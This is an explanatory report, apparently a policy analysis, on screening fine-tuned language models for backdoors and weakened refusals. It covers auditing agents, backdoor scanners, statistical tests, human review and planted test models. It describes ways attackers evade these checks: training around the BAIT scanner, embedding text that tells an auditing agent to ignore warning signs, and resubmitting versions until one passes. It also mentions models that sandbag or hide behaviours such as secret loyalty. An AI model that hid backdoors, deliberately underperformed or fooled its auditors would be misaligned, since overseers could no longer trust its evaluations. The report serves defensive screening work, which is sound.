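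A newer language model might also do better. The researchers point out that the agent learns ciphers from a few examples better than the models available when the cipher attack first appeared. In a comparison using only the training data and questions, OpenAI's o3 had a recall of 16.6 per cent, slightly below Sonnet 4's 20.3 per cent. Qwen 2.5 72B gave the harmless models suitably low scores, but it was too weak to draw out the harmful behaviour. Safeguards can make a more capable model less suitable. The researchers chose Sonnet 4 because the safeguards on Anthropic's larger Opus 4 made it refuse to deal with ciphers or with questions about weapons.

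### How reliable the 1 per cent is

The false alarm rate comes from 100 audits of harmless models, so 1 per cent means a single false alarm. With all the tools and a threshold of 9, the agent flagged one of these audits and 90 of the 160 audits of harmful models. At a threshold of 10, it raised no false alarms but flagged only 10 of the 160. If one more audit of a harmless model had scored 9, the false alarm rate at that threshold would have been 2 per cent. Getting it below 1 per cent would then have required a threshold of 10, which would have lost most of the recall.

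This also explains the strangest result in the table, that adding the tool for running code seems to raise recall from 4.2 to 56.2 per cent at a 1 per cent false alarm rate. The two sets of tools have nearly the same recall at a 5 per cent false alarm rate and the same AUROC, 0.811, so the difference at 1 per cent probably comes from the scores of a few harmless audits. The sets of tools that reached more than 40 per cent recall with no false alarms look more reliable, though their results also depend on the same five harmless models.

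The more serious weakness is that there were only five harmless models. Repeated audits of one model give little information about other models, just as repeated training runs on one dataset give little information about other datasets. Even if the agent never consistently failed any of the five, the zero-error formula implies that it could still consistently fail up to 45 per cent of harmless fine-tunes.

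The agent gave high scores to some of the five, and its reasons were not always bad. It rated the protein model as risky because it mistook the training data for false medical information. It was also concerned that someone could use the teaching examples of insecure code to find ways of attacking software. Egler and colleagues warn that a strong enough agent can get harmful answers out of an ordinary model by pressing hard. Asking the base model each harmful question too helps, because an answer that both models give is not the result of fine-tuning.

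A screener could measure the false alarm rate much better by auditing a few hundred clean fine-tunes once each. A basic audit costs about $1, so auditing 300 would cost about $300. Making 300 new fine-tunes would cost another $36,000 at the $120 each that the researchers paid, but a provider that already has clean fine-tunes from setting its diff threshold can use those.

### Combining ten audits

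Repeated audits of the same fine-tune can disagree, because the agent may focus too much on a few training examples and miss the important ones. Egler and colleagues therefore had ten agents audit the model separately, then had another agent read their reports, investigate further and give the final score. When the agents had only the training data and questions, this raised recall at zero false alarms from 5.6 to 49.4 per cent.

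It would be much cruder to flag a model whenever any of the ten audits fails it, because false alarms would add up as well. If each audit independently had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly failing a harmless model, this rule would flag 40 per cent of harmless models. The final agent can avoid many of these false alarms because the researchers instruct it to gather more evidence when the ten audits disagree.

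The researchers give no cost for the combined audit. Its ten basic audits cost about $10, and the final audit probably costs more than $1 because the agent has to read the other ten. For the 109 flagged models in the worked example, the total would be at least $1,200 a month, compared with $109 for one basic audit of each. At a 1 per cent false alarm rate, the combined audit had a recall of 50.7 per cent and the basic audit had 20.3 per cent, so the combined audit would catch about 2.7 more of the nine harmful models. The extra expense is trivial compared with the illustrative cost of $100,000 per miss.

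The combined audit has a smaller advantage over a single agent with better tools. With the tailored test, one agent had a recall of 45.3 per cent, four points below the combined audit, and raised no false alarms. Nobody has published results for ten agents that all have the tailored test.

### Tests that need no training data

A hub without a model's training data can still try to elicit a backdoor trigger from the model. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, start with an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, and feed each answer back to the model as the next prompt. They reason that the conversation will drift towards the fine-tuning data and may eventually include a trigger. The method needs neither the weights nor the base model, so it also works on uploads that have no valid diff.

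The test covered six backdoored models of 3 to 15 billion parameters, with 20 starting prompts for each model and up to ten steps per conversation. Only 19.2 per cent of the conversations revealed a backdoor, but at least one conversation revealed one in five of the six models. Repeating the same prompt revealed a backdoor in only one of the 120 cases. If every conversation had an independent 19.2 per cent chance of success, 20 conversations would expose a model about 99 per cent of the time. None revealed a backdoor in the sixth model, so running more conversations may help little with a resistant model.

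Two of the 25 positive results were false because the researchers searched for keywords, which sometimes appeared in harmless text. Stopping after four steps removed the false positives and still exposed all five models. That takes 80 answers per model, or about 8,700 a month for the flagged models in the worked example. However, the backdoors were unusually easy to find. The training data covered 11 types of attack, so the conversation could hit many different triggers by chance, and the backdoors produced explicitly malicious text. Hasan and Hossain would probably have had less success with a single rare trigger that made the model's advice slightly worse.

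Other scanners try to reconstruct the hidden output. Hasan and Hossain describe one called BAIT, which tries each token in the vocabulary as the first token of the output. It then repeatedly adds the token with the highest average probability of coming next across many harmless prompts. A backdoor with a fixed reply makes each word of that reply so likely to follow the previous ones that the model continues the sequence even without the trigger. On 153 language models, BAIT had an average AUROC of 0.98, which corresponds to a recall of about 72 per cent at a 1 per cent false alarm rate under the bell-curve assumption used earlier. An attacker can evade BAIT by training the model to use parts of the hidden reply in harmless answers. BAIT should also work less well on behaviour with no fixed wording, such as compliance with harmful requests.

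Microsoft's scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, looks for the trigger instead. Models tend to memorise their training data, so the scanner first gives the model prompts with no content and collects its output, which may include some of the poisoned examples. Petrowitsch and colleagues tried this step alone, with 2,000 samples from each of their models. The trigger never ranked higher than 2,950th among the leaked words. This is a poor result, but it doesn't cover the scanner's later steps, which reconstruct and test possible triggers.

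### A test for a general shift in behaviour

Accidentally weakened refusals are a different problem because they affect many ordinary answers slightly instead of a few drastically. The screener has to decide whether the fine-tuned model behaves worse than its base or only did worse on a few questions by chance. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a statistical test for this that limits false alarms and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

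The test works like a series of bets, starting with $1 of imaginary money. Both models are given the same prompt, and a separate program scores each answer from 0 to 1 for some behaviour, such as toxicity. A small neural network, trained on the earlier answers, then bets on which model will have the worse score. The test reports a change when the money reaches $20. If the two models behave identically, no betting strategy can make money on average, and the chance of a false alarm is at most 5 per cent, however long the test runs. Raising the target to $100 lowers that limit to 1 per cent.

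Suppose the network has settled on a bet that multiplies the money by 1.2 when the fine-tune's answer is clearly worse, by 0.8 when the base model's is, and by 1 when they are about equal. If the fine-tune is worse on 30 per cent of prompts and better on 10 per cent, the money grows by an average of about 3.3 per cent per prompt. It reaches $20 after about 90 prompts and $100 after about 140, so reducing the false alarm rate to a fifth takes about 50 per cent more prompts. A real test takes longer, because the network first has to learn how to bet.

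Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and saved ten versions of each during fine-tuning. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected nearly 80 per cent of even the least-changed versions, and needed fewer prompts for the others. When they compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds, the false alarm rate stayed below 5 per cent.

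But this false alarm rate applies only to unchanged models, and every fine-tune has changed. The researchers therefore added a tolerance, which reduces the money slightly after every bet so that small shifts no longer trigger an alert. They first set it to the size of the shift caused by changing a model's sampling settings, which control how randomly it chooses words. With this tolerance, the test flagged all five models that they had fine-tuned on ordinary tasks, in every run. A screener using it would flag nearly every harmless fine-tune that had become slightly more toxic, so most of the 100 false alerts in the worked example could fail the test.

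A larger tolerance lets more of these models pass, but the right size isn't obvious. One candidate was the distance between the base model and a fine-tune designed to refuse less, but a model fine-tuned on ordinary tasks (describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences) was more toxic than that fine-tune and further from the base. A screener could instead run the test on clean fine-tunes and choose a tolerance that lets most of them pass, much as it chooses a diff threshold.

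Testing several behaviours increases the number of false alarms. If a screener ran a separate test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate for each of the 13 safety categories that OpenAI uses, and the results were independent, an unchanged model would fail at least one test 49 per cent of the time. Raising the target for each test from $20 to $260 reduces the overall false-alarm rate to at most 5 per cent. In the invented example, reaching $260 takes about 170 prompts per category.

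Richter and colleagues say they did not design the test for backdoors, because it looks for differences across a whole set of prompts. If none of the prompts contains the trigger, the two models' answers will be much the same, and the test will correctly find no general shift.

### What a passed test shows

A pass is evidence only against the kinds of harm the test could have detected. Before testing, a flagged model in the worked example has an 8.3 per cent chance of being harmful. Suppose an audit recognises one type of attack 90 per cent of the time and another type 5 per cent of the time, and passes 99 per cent of harmless models. A pass would reduce the chance that the model is harmful to 0.9 per cent if all the harmful models used the first type, but only to 8.0 per cent if they all used the second. Attackers tend to settle on attacks that pass the audit, so the second figure could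 become the more realistic one.

The same reasoning applies to individual triggers. If a fine-tune behaves normally on 30 varied prompts that contain a suspected trigger, the screener can be 95 per cent confident that this trigger causes harmful behaviour on less than about 10 per cent of similar prompts. This result is not evidence about any other trigger. The screener should therefore record which triggers, codes, languages and subjects it tested, so that it can retest the model if a new type of attack becomes known.

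Investigators can also fail to find anything because of their own limits. In an exercise described by Kocher and colleagues, auditors examined five models, two of which were deliberately underperforming on certain tasks, and classified only one of the five correctly. An attacker could also mislead an auditing agent by writing in the training data that the dataset is harmless and that the agent should ignore any signs to the contrary. Egler and colleagues tried to distract their own agent and failed, but they think a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

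## Human review and what to do with a flagged model

The audit gives each flagged fine-tune a risk score. A person should then decide whether the developer may use or publish the model, because audits can pass harmful models and fail harmless ones. A developer whose model fails will also expect a person to have looked at the evidence.

### What a reviewer needs to see

A raw diff score means little to a reviewer because its normal range depends on the base model and the adapter's rank. It is more useful to know that a model scored higher than, say, 997 of 1,000 clean fine-tunes with the same base and rank. The reviewer also needs the probability that the alert is correct, since that figure makes it easy to forget how rare harmful models are. In the worked example, the probability is 8.3 per cent after a diff alert alone and 83.5 per cent if the model also failed the audit, assuming the two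 tiers make independent errors.

The file should also contain the words or subjects that the model diff points to, the developer's stated purpose for the model, and transcripts of the behavioural tests alongside the base model's answers. If the diff points mostly to words about whales and the developer runs a marine museum, the reviewer can probably release the model once it has passed tests on that subject. If the developer says the model drafts contracts, the reviewer should ask why words about whales appear and order more tests. But an attacker can invent a plausible purpose, so a stated purpose should never outweigh a harmful answer that the base model doesn't give.

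Evidence from computer security suggests that the file's layout matters too. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested 12 analysts at a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches an organisation's computer systems for signs of attack. The analysts had 30 minutes to judge six cases taken from their own centre's past alarms and explain each decision. They got 60 of the 72 decisions right but correctly explained only 22 of those 60. In one case, where ordinary work by software developers had set off the alarms, eleven analysts recognised a false alarm but only one could explain why it was false.

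Analysts often complained of missing information, but nearly all of it was in the logs or in a database of the company's equipment. The best performers checked several sources against one another, while experience and confidence did not predict good explanations. The limit of about five minutes per case probably made the explanations worse. Even so, a screener would do well to put the main facts on one page, with the full transcripts available. Reviewers should also have to record which evidence decided the case, because nobody can answer an appeal properly without that record.

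### Matching the decision to the evidence

A reviewer can release a model, release it with a label or limits, hold it for more tests, block it, or remove it if it is already in use. The table suggests how strong the evidence should be for each decision.

| Evidence | Decision | What to tell the developer |
|---|---|---|
| The stated purpose explains what the diff points to, and relevant tests find nothing | Release | That a routine check caused any delay |
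| Refusals are somewhat weaker, or the developer openly declares a risky behaviour | Release with a label or limits | What the tests found and which limits apply |
| The readout has no obvious explanation, or repeated audits disagree | Hold for more tests | What information would help, and when the hold ends |
| The model shows harmful behaviour that a second reviewer can reproduce and the base model does not share | Block | The type of behaviour, an example and how to appeal |
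| The same evidence, for a model already in use | Remove | The same, with a separate warning to users |

A provider could limit a model to the customer's own staff, and a hub could make users request access. Labels suit models that researchers publish openly to study attacks. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a news article, reports that the security company JFrog flagged about 100 worrisome models on Hugging Face, and that other security researchers may have uploaded some of them. A hub might allow a backdoored model whose description explains the backdoor, but remove the same model if its description calls it a helpful assistant.

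A label should state which tests the model passed, or that nobody could test it. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes two malicious test files that Hugging Face labelled "Safe" because none of its scanners supported their format. A diff screen could give an equally misleading label to a fine-tune whose base model is unknown.

At the $500 assumed earlier for a wrongful block, the cost rule would justify blocking most models flagged by the diff, with no further evidence. The table requires more evidence before a block because a hold prevents just as much harm while it lasts and only delays an honest developer. That advantage disappears if the hold has no deadline. A hub that publishes uploads immediately would also have to hide the model during the hold, or people could keep downloading it.

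### Notices and appeals

An honest developer needs enough detail to fix the problem, such as a prompt, the model's harmful answer and the base model's refusal. The screener should keep the exact diff score, the threshold and the full list of tests private, because an attacker could use them to adjust a model until it passes. An attacker can still learn from an example which behaviour the screener found, but that risk seems acceptable because the example lets developers understand and challenge the block.

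A different reviewer should handle the appeal and read the evidence before seeing the first reviewer's decision. The second reviewer can then repeat the failed test with new prompts and consider the developer's explanation. If the harmful behaviour does not recur, that may be due to chance, so a few more runs are worthwhile before the reviewer clears the model.

Developers will also change their data and try again, which gives attackers more chances to pass. In the worked example, a harmful model has about a 44 per cent chance of passing the audit. If an attacker submits three versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 82 per cent. The screener should therefore link each new version to the earlier ones and repeat the test that the previous version failed.

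Blocking models on the diff score alone would still require people to review appeals. In the worked example, it would block about 100 harmless fine-tunes a month. If half of their developers appealed and each appeal took two hours to review, reviewers would spend 100 hours a month on appeals.

### What Microsoft and OpenAI do now

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes checks on fine-tunes of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4. After checking the training data, Microsoft trains the model and holds simulated conversations with it before the customer can deploy it. Microsoft tests for violent, sexual, hateful and self-harm content, and customers can't change the thresholds. If the model fails, Microsoft names the categories it failed, tells the customer to review the data and resubmit the job, and does not charge for the training.

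Microsoft keeps only the verdict on whether a model is deployable. This protects customers' privacy, but a reviewer handling a later complaint would presumably have to rerun the tests to see what went wrong. The page does not describe a way to appeal.

OpenAI runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models, according to its *Safety checks* page. Neither this page nor Microsoft's describes comparing a fine-tuned model's weights or activations with those of its base model, though the companies may do this without disclosing it.

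OpenAI describes in more detail how it responds to suspicious requests, which is separate from screening fine-tunes. It may first delay an answer while it runs more checks. If an organisation's requests repeatedly look high-risk, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If they continue, it cuts off the organisation's access to GPT-5, usually after seven days. It can also block an individual user of a customer's product, but says it currently cannot unblock one. A fine-tuning provider with the same limitation could not reverse a mistaken block even after a successful appeal.

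Customers have reported rejections that look like mistakes. In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a dataset passed and later failed, although it hadn't changed. In another thread, *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer reported that OpenAI had accepted a training file for GPT-3.5 but rejected it as unsafe for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models. The customer had run the file through OpenAI's public moderation model, which flagged none of the examples. Another user complained that the same dataset was blocked a month later.

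These posts are individual complaints, so they don't show how often wrongful rejections happen. A dataset that passes a moderation model may still be harmful, because some attacks use only examples that look innocent individually. A provider that has improved its tests may also be right to reject an unchanged dataset it previously accepted. If the provider records which versions of the tests and threshold it used, it can at least tell the customer what changed.

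Delay can make a wrongful rejection permanent. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, since July 2, 2026, only organisations that have recently used a fine-tuned model can start new fine-tuning jobs. If a customer won an appeal after OpenAI stops all new jobs in January 2027, the customer could not resubmit the job, so OpenAI would have to release the rejected model.

### How many reviewers

If a person reviews every alert in the worked example and each review takes two hours, the 109 alerts take 218 hours a month. A full-time reviewer works about 160 hours a month, so the screener needs two reviewers. If the audit comes first and reviewers see only the models that fail it, about six alerts remain, and reviewing them takes about 12 hours a month.

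The 12-hour figure holds only if the two tiers make independent errors. If a fifth of the diff screen's false alerts also fail the audit, reviewers get about 25 models and need 50 hours. The lower diff threshold considered earlier sends about 1,190 models to the audit, which leaves about 18 for human review, or 35 hours. Reviewing all 1,190 without the audit would take 2,380 hours, the work of 15 people.

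Reviewing only failed audits also means that about four harmful models a month pass the audit and are cleared without human review. Reviewing the other 103 flagged models would cost about $15,400 a month at an illustrative $75 an hour. At $100,000 per miss, this would pay for itself if reviewers found one more harmful model every six months. They would probably have to try new triggers or subjects to find it, because rereading transcripts from a test that missed the backdoor is unlikely to reveal it.

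### When alerts arrive faster than reviewers close them

One reviewer can close 80 of the 109 diff alerts a month, so the backlog grows by 29 a month. After six months, 174 alerts are waiting, and a new one waits more than two months if the reviewer takes them in order. If the screener holds models during that time, it delays about 11 honest developers for every harmful model it stops. If it releases them, the harmful ones are in use for two months before anyone checks them.

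The order of review makes a large difference. If the reviewer skips 29 alerts at random, the skipped alerts will include 2.4 of the nine harmful models on average. Raising the threshold until the screen produces only 80 alerts would lose an average of 0.2 harmful models, under the same bell-curve assumption as before, because most of the alerts it removes are harmless. Reviewing the highest scores first has the same effect. A screener that can't hire another reviewer should therefore drop the lowest-scoring alerts openly instead of pressing the reviewer to work faster.

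A team with barely enough capacity will still build up a queue. Let λ be the number of alerts that arrive each month and μ the number the team can close. If alerts arrive at random and review times vary a lot, a standard queueing formula gives an average of λ/(μ − λ) open alerts and an average time to a decision of 1/(μ − λ) months.

| Alerts the team can close a month | Average open alerts | Average time to a decision |
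|---|---|---|
| 80 | Grows by 29 a month | Keeps growing |
| 112 | 36 | 10 days |
| 120 | 10 | 3 days |
| 160 | 2 | Less than a day |

Real alerts may come in bursts, which makes the delays longer. If 200 customers fine-tune on a new dataset that produces high scores, a team that can close 160 alerts a month has room for only 51 extra ones, so it needs about four months to catch up. Reviewers could examine a few of these models closely and apply a lighter check to the rest. They shouldn't clear the whole group automatically, because an attacker could add a backdoor to the same popular dataset.

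Exact copies of a model are safer to group. In *Hugging Face Unsafe Models*, the security company Mend describes checking models that Hugging Face has tagged as unsafe and showing its customers whether each tag is correct. With a shared record like this, customers don't each have to investigate the same false alarm.

### Reviewers who see mostly false alarms

In the worked example, a reviewer who handles every diff alert sees about 11 harmless models for each harmful one. Analysts in security operations centres have long worked under similar conditions. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven centres. Fourteen of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives. The 99 per cent in the title is one lead analyst's estimate. One survey respondent likewise said that 1 in 100 investigated alerts was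 a real threat, but another said 50 in 200, a false-alarm rate of 75 per cent.

Most of these alarms were what one interviewee called benign triggers, where the tool correctly detects something but the cause is legitimate. One company sold a folding table called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. A fine-tune on Kashmiri may be a benign trigger for a diff screen, since the large change is real but harmless. Reviewers should record benign triggers separately from technical errors, such as a comparison with the wrong base model. Better information about customers' purposes would help with benign triggers, while technical errors require fixing the screen.

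Alahmadi and colleagues warn that constant false alarms can exhaust analysts and make them stop responding. They cite Target, the American retailer, which suffered a major theft of card data in 2013. A newly installed tool detected the malware and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had switched that function off. Distrust of false alarms may explain both decisions.

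Incentives can also distort decisions. One interviewee said that analysts who serve outside customers are often afraid not to report an alarm, so they report too many. Others work under pressure to close as many cases as possible. A reviewer who is blamed for every harmful release, but hears nothing about wrongful blocks, will tend to block too many fine-tuned models. A target for closed cases would encourage reviewers to make whichever decision is quickest.

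The evidence on how much fatigue reduces accuracy is weak. Alahmadi and colleagues collected opinions and did not measure missed attacks. They also cite an earlier study in which practitioners did not consider false positives a significant problem. Moosmann and colleagues measured decisions, but two of their six cases were real threats, a much higher share than analysts normally see. Even then, the analysts recognised the real threats in only 19 of 24 decisions (79 per cent).

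If reviewers of fine-tunes did only as well as reviewers of network alarms, they would release about one of the five harmful models that fail the audit each month, and overall recall would fall from 51 to 40 per cent. The analogy is loose, and a two-hour model review should be more accurate than a five-minute alarm review. Still, letting a reviewer overrule the audit adds another stage at which a harmful model can be missed, and a second opinion before releasing a model with a high audit score would take only a few hours a month.

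### False alarms from file scanners on Hugging Face

The closest large-scale experience with flagged models comes from scanners that look for malicious code in model files. These scanners do not test what a model has learned, so their error rates don't apply to diff screening. Many examine Pickle files, which can run code on a user's computer as soon as the model loads.

JFrog (2025) analysed every model that Hugging Face had marked "unsafe" because of a Pickle scan and concluded that more than 96 per cent were false positives. Over 28,000 other models had the label "suspicious", and JFrog says this leads users to ignore the label. JFrog sells a competing scanner, so it has a reason to stress these errors.

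*DITTO*, a later study by Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), found much the same among popular models. The researchers collected the scan results for 8,859 files from recent repositories with more than 1,000 downloads a month. Hugging Face had marked 5,840 files as safe, 2,998 with a caution and 21 as unsafe. The researchers manually inspected all 21 files marked unsafe and found them harmless. Malicious files may rarely become popular, so the unsafe label could be more accurate for less popular files.

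Qin and colleagues also tested PickleScan, the scanner Hugging Face uses, on harmless files. It wrongly flagged 177 of the 697 files it could read, or 25 per cent. In the worked example, a diff screen with that false alarm rate would produce about 2,500 false alerts a month, enough to occupy more than 30 full-time reviewers.

Many of the errors occur because the scanners flag files that mention certain functions attackers use, even though ordinary models use them too. Most of the 21 "unsafe" files were fine-tunes of YOLO, a family of object-detection models, and used one such function to rebuild the model. Hugging Face also displays the most severe label that any of its scanners assigns. This catches harmful files that only one scanner recognises, but it also passes on each scanner's false alarms.

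Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, follows what each suspicious function does and gives a language model only the relevant steps. For one malicious file, this reduced a record of 258 steps to two. On 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, DITTO caught every malicious one and wrongly flagged an average of 0.7 per cent of the harmless ones. These are the developers' own results, but they support giving reviewers a short account of the context instead of a bare warning or a complete log.

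Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) defends a stricter policy. The company, which scans models for Hugging Face, flags any file that can run arbitrary code, whatever its apparent purpose, because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. By April 2025 it had found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. Attackers can also disguise a harmful fine-tune with a believable description, so reviewers should test a model on the subjects that the diff points to before releasing it on the basis of its stated purpose.

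## Finding missed models and keeping the threshold valid

Reviewers mostly investigate models that the diff screen has flagged. Their verdicts show which flags were false alarms, but a harmful model that scored below the threshold goes unrecorded unless someone later complains about it. In the worked example, a month's records might list nine harmful models, all of them flagged, so recall would appear to be 100 per cent when it was really 90. If recall were only 30 per cent, the records would list three harmful models, all flagged, and recall would still appear to be 100 per cent.

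### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008) give an invented example in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of 500 patients. Of those 100, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among patients who have a biopsy, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers, or 91 per cent.

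The standard correction, by Begg and Greenes, assumes that among patients with the same scan result, cancer is as common in those without a biopsy as in those with one. That gives about 67 cancers among the abnormal scans and 50 among the normal ones, so recall is 67 out of 117, or 57 per cent. The correction can have a smaller effect in real data. It lowered recall from 97 to 86 per cent in *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, a study of breast cancer diagnosis.

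For a screener, let F be the number of flagged models and U the number of unflagged ones. Let h_F and h_U be the shares of investigated models in each group that turn out to be harmful. Then

recall = F × h_F / (F × h_F + U × h_U).

*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) sets out the key assumption that the decision to investigate may depend on recorded test results, but not directly on whether the condition is present. The formula also requires investigating some unflagged models, since otherwise h_U is unknown. Day and colleagues therefore recommend checking a random share of the negatives.

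Investigations that follow complaints violate this assumption. Suppose reviewers investigate 50 unflagged models because users complained, and find one harmful. The formula assumes those 50 are typical of all 9,891 unflagged models, so it gives an estimate of about 198 missed models and a recall of 4 per cent. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) point out in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* that the data can't show whether the assumption holds, so the screener has to record why it investigated each model.

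A different error is to treat a lack of complaints as proof that a model is harmless. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of a simple test for ruling out elbow fractures. Doctors planned to X-ray patients who failed the test and telephone those who passed, but 181 patients who passed had an X-ray anyway. A corrected analysis using these X-rays showed that a pass was less reliable than the study had reported, and fell short of the 97 per cent reliability it was meant to have. Complaints are an even weaker check on fine-tunes, because most users of a backdoored model will never type its trigger.

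### Random audits of unflagged models

Suppose the screener audits 300 of the 9,891 unflagged models at random and finds nothing harmful. By the 3/n rule used earlier, up to 1 per cent of the unflagged models, or about 99, could still be harmful. In this example, only one is. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same rule to surgeons. With nine harmful models among the alerts, the audit result is consistent with recall anywhere from 8 to 100 per cent.

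The corrected estimate is no more helpful, because it will never equal the true recall of 90 per cent. In 97 months out of 100, the sample will not include the one missed model, and the formula will give 100 per cent. In the other three, the formula will scale that one model up to 33 and give 21 per cent.

Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in simulations of a screening programme with 5,000 people. When only a tenth of them had the definitive test, the corrected AUROC ranged from 0.577 to 0.860 in the middle 95 per cent of simulations, although the true value was 0.750. They estimate that such a study is about as precise as one with 100 people who all have the definitive test.

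These figures assume a perfect audit. If the audit recognises only 56.2 per cent of harmful models, there could be up to about 176 missed models after 300 clean results, instead of 99. The audit will also wrongly fail about three of the 300, so a person has to check each failure. Without that check, the three false failures would lead to an estimate of 99 missed models.

An audit that misses some harmful models can still estimate recall correctly if it detects the same share of them among flagged and unflagged models, because that share cancels out of the formula. But a backdoor that leaves a faint trace in the weights may also be hard to elicit. The audit would then detect a smaller share of the harmful models the screen missed than of those it flagged, and the estimate of recall would be too high.

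Lawyers face a similar problem when software selects which documents to read in a lawsuit. They call the share of unread documents that are relevant "elusion". *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes a fixation in that field on samples of 2,399 documents, enough to estimate elusion to within 2 percentage points. That margin is for the worst case. If a sample of 2,399 contained no relevant documents, the upper limit on elusion would be about 0.125 per cent. For the screener, the same limit would still allow up to 12 missed models and a recall as low as 43 per cent.

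The screener would need to audit about 7,700 of the 9,891 models, without error, to be 95 per cent confident that it had not missed two or more harmful ones. The audit in the worked example couldn't provide that confidence even if it examined every model, because it would pass both of two harmful models 19 per cent of the time.

Random audits are much better at measuring common problems than rare ones. If 5 per cent of unflagged models had weakened refusals, 300 audits that reliably recognised the problem would find about 15 of them, enough to estimate the true share at roughly 3 to 8 per cent.

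The screener can also audit more of the models that scored just below the threshold. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, the roughly 1,100 highest-scoring unflagged models include about nine tenths of the missed harmful ones. An audit of 300 from this group has about a 25 per cent chance of including the missed model, compared with 3 per cent for 300 chosen from all the unflagged models. The correction still works if the screener applies it to each range of scores separately. Some audits should cover the lowest scores too, because a model altered by an unfamiliar attack may have an ordinary score.

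### Planted harmful models

The other remedy is to make harmful fine-tunes, submit them like any other upload and count how many the screen flags. If it flags 45 of 50, its recall on these planted models is 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 78 to 97 per cent. If the ten real harmful models each month resemble the planted ones, the screen misses between 0.3 and 2.2 of them a month on average.

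| | Random audits | Planted models |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 300 unflagged models | 50 harmful models |
| Result | None harmful | 45 flagged |
| Recall consistent with the result | 8–100% | 78–97% |
| Attacks covered | Any that the audit can recognise | Only those like the plants |
| Illustrative cost | $300, plus review of about three false failures | $6,000 at $120 a model |

Planted models give a much more precise estimate of recall than random audits do, but only for the types of attack that were planted. Suppose the 50 planted models cover five types of attack, ten of each, and the five that the screen misses are all of one type. Estimated recall for that type is then only 50 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 19 to 81 per cent. Since attackers tend to adopt whichever methods escape detection, a screener should report recall for each type as well as overall, and continue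 some random audits in case real attacks include a type that nobody thought to plant.

Airports have long tested security officers with planted threats. Their software adds stored images of guns, knives or bombs to X-ray images of real luggage and records how often officers notice them. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that officers at one European airport detected 88 per cent of the added images. At many airports, officers whose detection rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they resume screening.

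But some of these images look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 officers rate 600 of them, and 34 per cent showed a badly placed object or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. In the extreme case where officers caught all of those because they looked wrong, they would have caught only 82 per cent of the realistic ones. The problem was more common when the software added a threat to loose items in a tray (65 per cent of images) than to a bag (8 per cent).

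### Choosing plants and disguising them

Planted fine-tunes can be easier to detect than real harmful models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* warns that models trained on a single theme, as most test models are, may be poor stand-ins for models with broader training. The researchers suspect that the strong traces this training leaves in activations are a form of overfitting. Testing a screen only on such models would overstate its recall. Mixing unrelated data into the training makes a plant more realistic but can prevent it from learning the harmful behaviour, so the screener must check that each plant has learned it.

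The training method matters as well as the behaviour. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. They taught each behaviour from either documents describing it or example conversations, and combined each approach with two methods of training the model not to confess. With its best tool, an investigating agent identified the behaviour in 83 to 87 per cent of audits of the models trained on documents. The agent's overall rate of 58 per cent implies a rate of only about 31 per cent for those trained on conversations. This agent questioned models instead of comparing weights, but a diff screen could easily have a similar weakness.

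The eight attacks that Egler and colleagues assembled are a reasonable starting list of behaviours. For each one, the screener should vary the base model, adapter rank, learning rate and amount of harmless data so that the mix roughly matches what real developers upload. The planted models should arrive through ordinary-looking accounts, with ordinary file names and descriptions. The detector's developers shouldn't see them, and the screener must not use them to train the detector or set its threshold. A hub must also prevent anyone from downloading them.

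Each planted harmful model should be paired with a harmless one trained on the same prompts but with normal answers, as in the controls Petrowitsch and colleagues used. If the screen flags 45 of 50 planted models but also 40 of their 50 harmless counterparts, it is mostly reacting to the prompts, and the 90 per cent detection rate is weak evidence that it recognises harm.

Plants and twins should not count in the ordinary statistics. With 50 plants in a month, the screen would produce 154 alerts, 54 of them harmful, and precision would appear to rise from 8 to 35 per cent. Most plants can leave the screen once they have a diff score, which saves reviewers' time. It is still worth sending a few to human review, because people overlook threats more often when threats are rare. Airports use planted images partly to counter this.

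### Why repeated testing inflates recall

If a screener keeps adjusting the threshold and testing again until recall reaches its target, the final recall figure is too high. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) explain why in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*. Suppose that lawyers want to find half of a large set of relevant documents. They pick ten of these documents at random beforehand, and stop reading when they have come across five of the ten. On average they will have found only about 45 per cent of the whole set, because the fifth often turns up by chance before they have reached half.

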